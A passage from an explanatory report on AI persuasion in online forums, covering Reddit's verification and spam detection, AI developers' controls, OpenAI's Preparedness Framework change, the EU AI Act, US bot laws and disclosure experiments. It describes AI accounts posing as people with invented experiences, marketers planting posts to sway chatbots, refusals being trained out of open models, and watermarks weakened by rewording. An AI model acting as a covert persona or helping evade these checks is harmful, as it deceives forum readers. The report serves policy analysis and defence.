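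Many users objected. Some said they would leave if Reddit made identity checks mandatory, however well it protected their data. Others feared that people wrongly flagged as bots would have to hand over biometric data to get their accounts back. Reddit also plans to consider comments that call someone a bot, so users could try to trigger checks on people whose opinions they dislike.

Schroeder and colleagues point out that real-name rules can endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, that millions of people online have no identity documents, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They suggest letting people verify themselves and then post anonymously, with repeat checks to catch stolen accounts.

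Verification also doesn't stop a real person from posting AI-written text. Huffman declined to restrict such text across the site and left the question to individual forums. Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed Reddit's check because a researcher was behind each of them. That seems right if the check is a passkey. If Reddit had required a different person for each account, the team would have needed 34 people for its original accounts. Such a requirement could make it harder to fake a crowd, but it would hardly affect one person with one persona.

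The "[App]" label has a similar limit, because an operator who wants an account to pass as human won't register it as a bot. The label could even help such an operator if members start to assume that every unlabeled account is a person.

### AI enforcement and volunteer moderators

Reddit also uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour, starting when someone creates an account. In July 2026, it said its systems had caught 25,000 "spammy posts and comments" a day in the first quarter, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Users saw 20% less spam than a year earlier, or than in the previous three months, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. Either way, the figure covers only spam that Reddit can recognise, and it is least likely to recognise well-adapted comments.

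Much of this spam is marketing. Chatbots often draw on Reddit when they recommend products, so companies plant posts there, hoping chatbots will repeat them. Shanzila Ahmed, whose firm offers this service, told Bloomberg that Reddit had removed some of the firm's posts, but that the firm would keep posting replacements.

Volunteer moderators made more than 52% of removals in the second half of 2025. Each forum can set its own rules on AI and change them quickly. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* describes a forum on health and self-experimentation that changed its policy partly because of coordinated marketing. A rule against undisclosed AI gives moderators clear grounds to remove comments that break it, but it doesn't help them find such comments. Volunteer moderators also offer no protection in a forum that a marketer runs. Ahmed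 said some of her customers had got chatbots to cite them by creating and moderating their own forums.

Platforms can also show AI content to fewer people without deleting it. Fortune (2026) reports that Snapchat has stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed. Showing forum comments to fewer people would do less harm than deleting them when a detector is wrong, although the people affected might never find out.

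### What can AI developers control?

AI companies can set rules for customers, train models to refuse some requests, and ban accounts that break the rules. OpenAI (2025) describes teams that write and enforce its usage policies and monitor how people use its models.

Refusals work best when a request is obviously harmful. A request for a short, friendly post about loading bays looks the same whether it comes from a resident or from someone posing as twenty residents. A company is more likely to spot such an operation from a pattern of requests, such as an order for fifty tweets that should look spontaneous.

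An operator banned by one AI company can switch to another company's models. Companies can make this harder by sharing indicators, such as the web domains and account names an operation uses, with competitors and platforms. Platforms can also use these indicators to look for accounts that the AI company can't see. But a wrong indicator could get an innocent customer banned from several services at once.

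#### OpenAI's decision on persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models. In the first version, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons threats and model autonomy, but it removed persuasion in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company now tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

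Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion risk before releasing them. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, told them this was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said the change ignored groups at particular risk, including children and people in authoritarian states. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion on its list of risks to research.

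An unnamed safety researcher defended the decision to Goldman and Kahn, arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than the risk of a weapons attack. The argument about evaluation is weaker now that experiments with tens of thousands of people have measured persuasion fairly precisely. It is still reasonable to call the risk less clear-cut, because a model can use the same ability to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. Persuasion also fits OpenAI's last criterion poorly, since opinions can change back. But a company can test a model's persuasiveness without treating it as a weapon, and the results would help outsiders judge whether the company's other safeguards are enough.

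Such a test could still underestimate what customers can do with a model, since they can add a judge to choose its replies.

#### Open-weight models

Developers have much less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They can train these models to refuse harmful requests, but users can remove the refusals with further training, and developers have no account to ban. Stricter rules at OpenAI or Anthropic may therefore push capable operators towards open models, which some influence operations already use. The rules may still stop operators who lack the skill or money to run their own model.

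Open models also help defenders, who can use them to produce imitations for training detectors. Even if a developer withholds its next model, it can't recall the ones people have already downloaded.

### What does the EU's AI Act require?

The AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation and requires disclosure of some uses of AI. Its main rules on persuasion had all begun to apply by December 2026.

| Since | Rule |
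|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to disclose AI conversations, emotion recognition and some published text; machine-readable marks on the output of new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The same marks on the output of systems already on the market before August |

The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It applies only if the system seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Inventing an abuse survivor is plainly deceptive, but it would be hard to prove that a reader who changed their mind about a social issue suffered significant harm. The law firm Reed Smith notes that formal enforcement of the Act's bans began only in August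 2026.

Article 50's disclosure duties are broader but have large exceptions. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that AI systems must let people know they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. The duty applies only when the AI communicates directly with people. If the Station Road contractor ran a bot that answered shopkeepers by itself, the shopkeepers would have to be told it was an AI, but this duty would not apply if an employee copied each reply into the forum by hand.

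A separate duty covers AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, including local administration, so the contractor might have to label such posts. The duty does not apply if a knowledgeable person has reviewed the text's substance, not just its spelling, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act exempts personal, non-professional use, so the resident who posts under her own name does not have to label her posts.

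Article 50 would also apply to an AI persuader that reads body signals, like the headset system Wei and colleagues tested. Its operator would have to tell people that the system used emotion recognition, but not why.

Reddit would not have to label any of these comments. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that platforms are not responsible under Article 50 when they only carry other people's content. The Commission encourages platforms to keep any marks that AI companies have added.

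Those marks could eventually help moderators. Anthropic plans to mark Claude's text with patterns that can be checked with a secret key, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). The technology blogger John Gruber objected that this could make the writing worse and get human text flagged as AI-made. A pattern is also hard to fit into a two-sentence comment, and rewording can weaken it. AI companies must provide public tools for checking content, but EU DisinfoLab cites a test that found only some were doing so.

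Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These fines may worry a legitimate company, but a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to pay them.

### Bot laws in American states

California's bot law, passed in 2018 and in force since July 2019, prohibits people from misleading Californians about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Operators can comply by disclosing that it is a bot. Unlike the EU's advertising rules, the law can also cover unpaid comments.

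However, the law defines a bot narrowly, as an account whose posts are all or almost all automated, so it probably doesn't cover a person who pastes in AI-written replies. As passed, it also applied only to very large platforms and did not require them to look for bots. It usually wouldn't cover a bot's arguments about abortion or policing on r/ChangeMyView either, unless its operator wanted to influence an election.

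Other states have focused on commerce. Maine's 2025 law requires businesses to disclose their use of AI chatbots that consumers could mistake for humans. Utah requires some businesses to disclose AI when a customer clearly asks. California's AI Transparency Act, which has applied since August 2026, covers images, video and audio but not text.

### Does disclosure make AI less persuasive?

Telling people that a persuader is an AI seems to make little difference, but telling them its purpose can help. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both in July 2026. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because earlier conversations had shifted opinions on them.

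| What participants were told | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| The chatbot is an AI | 13.1 |
| The same, plus its aim, its method and its instruction to hide the aim | 6.3 |

One explanation for the first result is that the label gave people no new information, since 98–99% of each group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. This can't explain the similar result from Gallegos and colleagues, where labelling had no significant effect even though only 31% of participants who saw no label thought an AI had written the message.

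Some older studies did find a penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. That study measured people's judgements of the arguments, which can change even when their opinions don't. Wei and colleagues cite similar evidence from social media, where labels on synthetic posts changed people's beliefs about AI's involvement but had little effect on engagement.

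The fuller disclosure also made people argue back more and support stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the disclosure mattered, and they warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices. Disclosure also relies on the operator to state its purpose honestly, which a covert operator won't do.

A general warning about AI persuasion does not need the operator's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in opinion by about 48%. The general warning reduced it by 1.8 points in the first study and 3.2 points in the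 second, though the second result could be due to chance. Telling people which side the AI would take did not clearly strengthen the effect. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI overall.

Warnings may work less well on other subjects. In *Just the Facts*, a warning made no clear difference to how much people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell, though the study was too small to rule out a substantial effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted certain books to shoppers. The researchers concluded that an explicit warning and "Sponsored" labels were not enough to make people recognise the persuasion.

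None of these experiments tested a label on a persona in a forum, where it might matter more. If a comment claims to come from a café owner with twenty years on the street, readers could learn from a label that the experience may be invented, whereas a statistic about parking is just as true with a label as without one. Velez and colleagues note that companies that persuade openly are easier to regulate, and their results suggest that an AI company would have to argue openly to have much effect.

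### Audits and warnings for users

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously search for coordinated accounts and let outsiders audit the results. They want platforms to judge whether accounts are independent rather than whether their claims are true, so that platforms don't have to settle political arguments. Because fake accounts can increase a platform's advertising revenue, they doubt that voluntary measures will be enough. They suggest platforms that refuse could lose access to advertising markets or app stores.

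Audits could measure how much Reddit's systems miss, which its own figures can't show. An auditor could plant labelled test accounts in a closed copy of a forum and count how many the platform finds. But governments could abuse a mandate, for example by punishing platforms that host their critics, a danger Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. The systems could still mistake real grassroots campaigns for fake ones.

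The researchers also propose optional "AI shields" for users. A shield would mark posts that probably came from a swarm, briefly explain why, and let the user hide them or move them down the page. Readers would decide what to do with marked posts, and a mistake would not delete anyone's post. But where AI posts are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can mark more human posts than AI ones. If many members of the Station Road business group hid every marked post, a shopkeeper who had used translation software could lose much of her audience without knowing it. Swarm operators could also file false reports to get their opponents' posts marked.

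Schroeder and colleagues want AI developers to submit their most advanced models to standard persuasion tests, and they propose an international network of researchers and civil society groups to collect evidence about influence operations. To cover persuasion that adapts to a community, those tests would need to include the forum's rules, several accounts and a thread of other people's replies, not just one model in a private chat. A model that seems harmless alone may be more persuasive when other accounts appear to agree with it.
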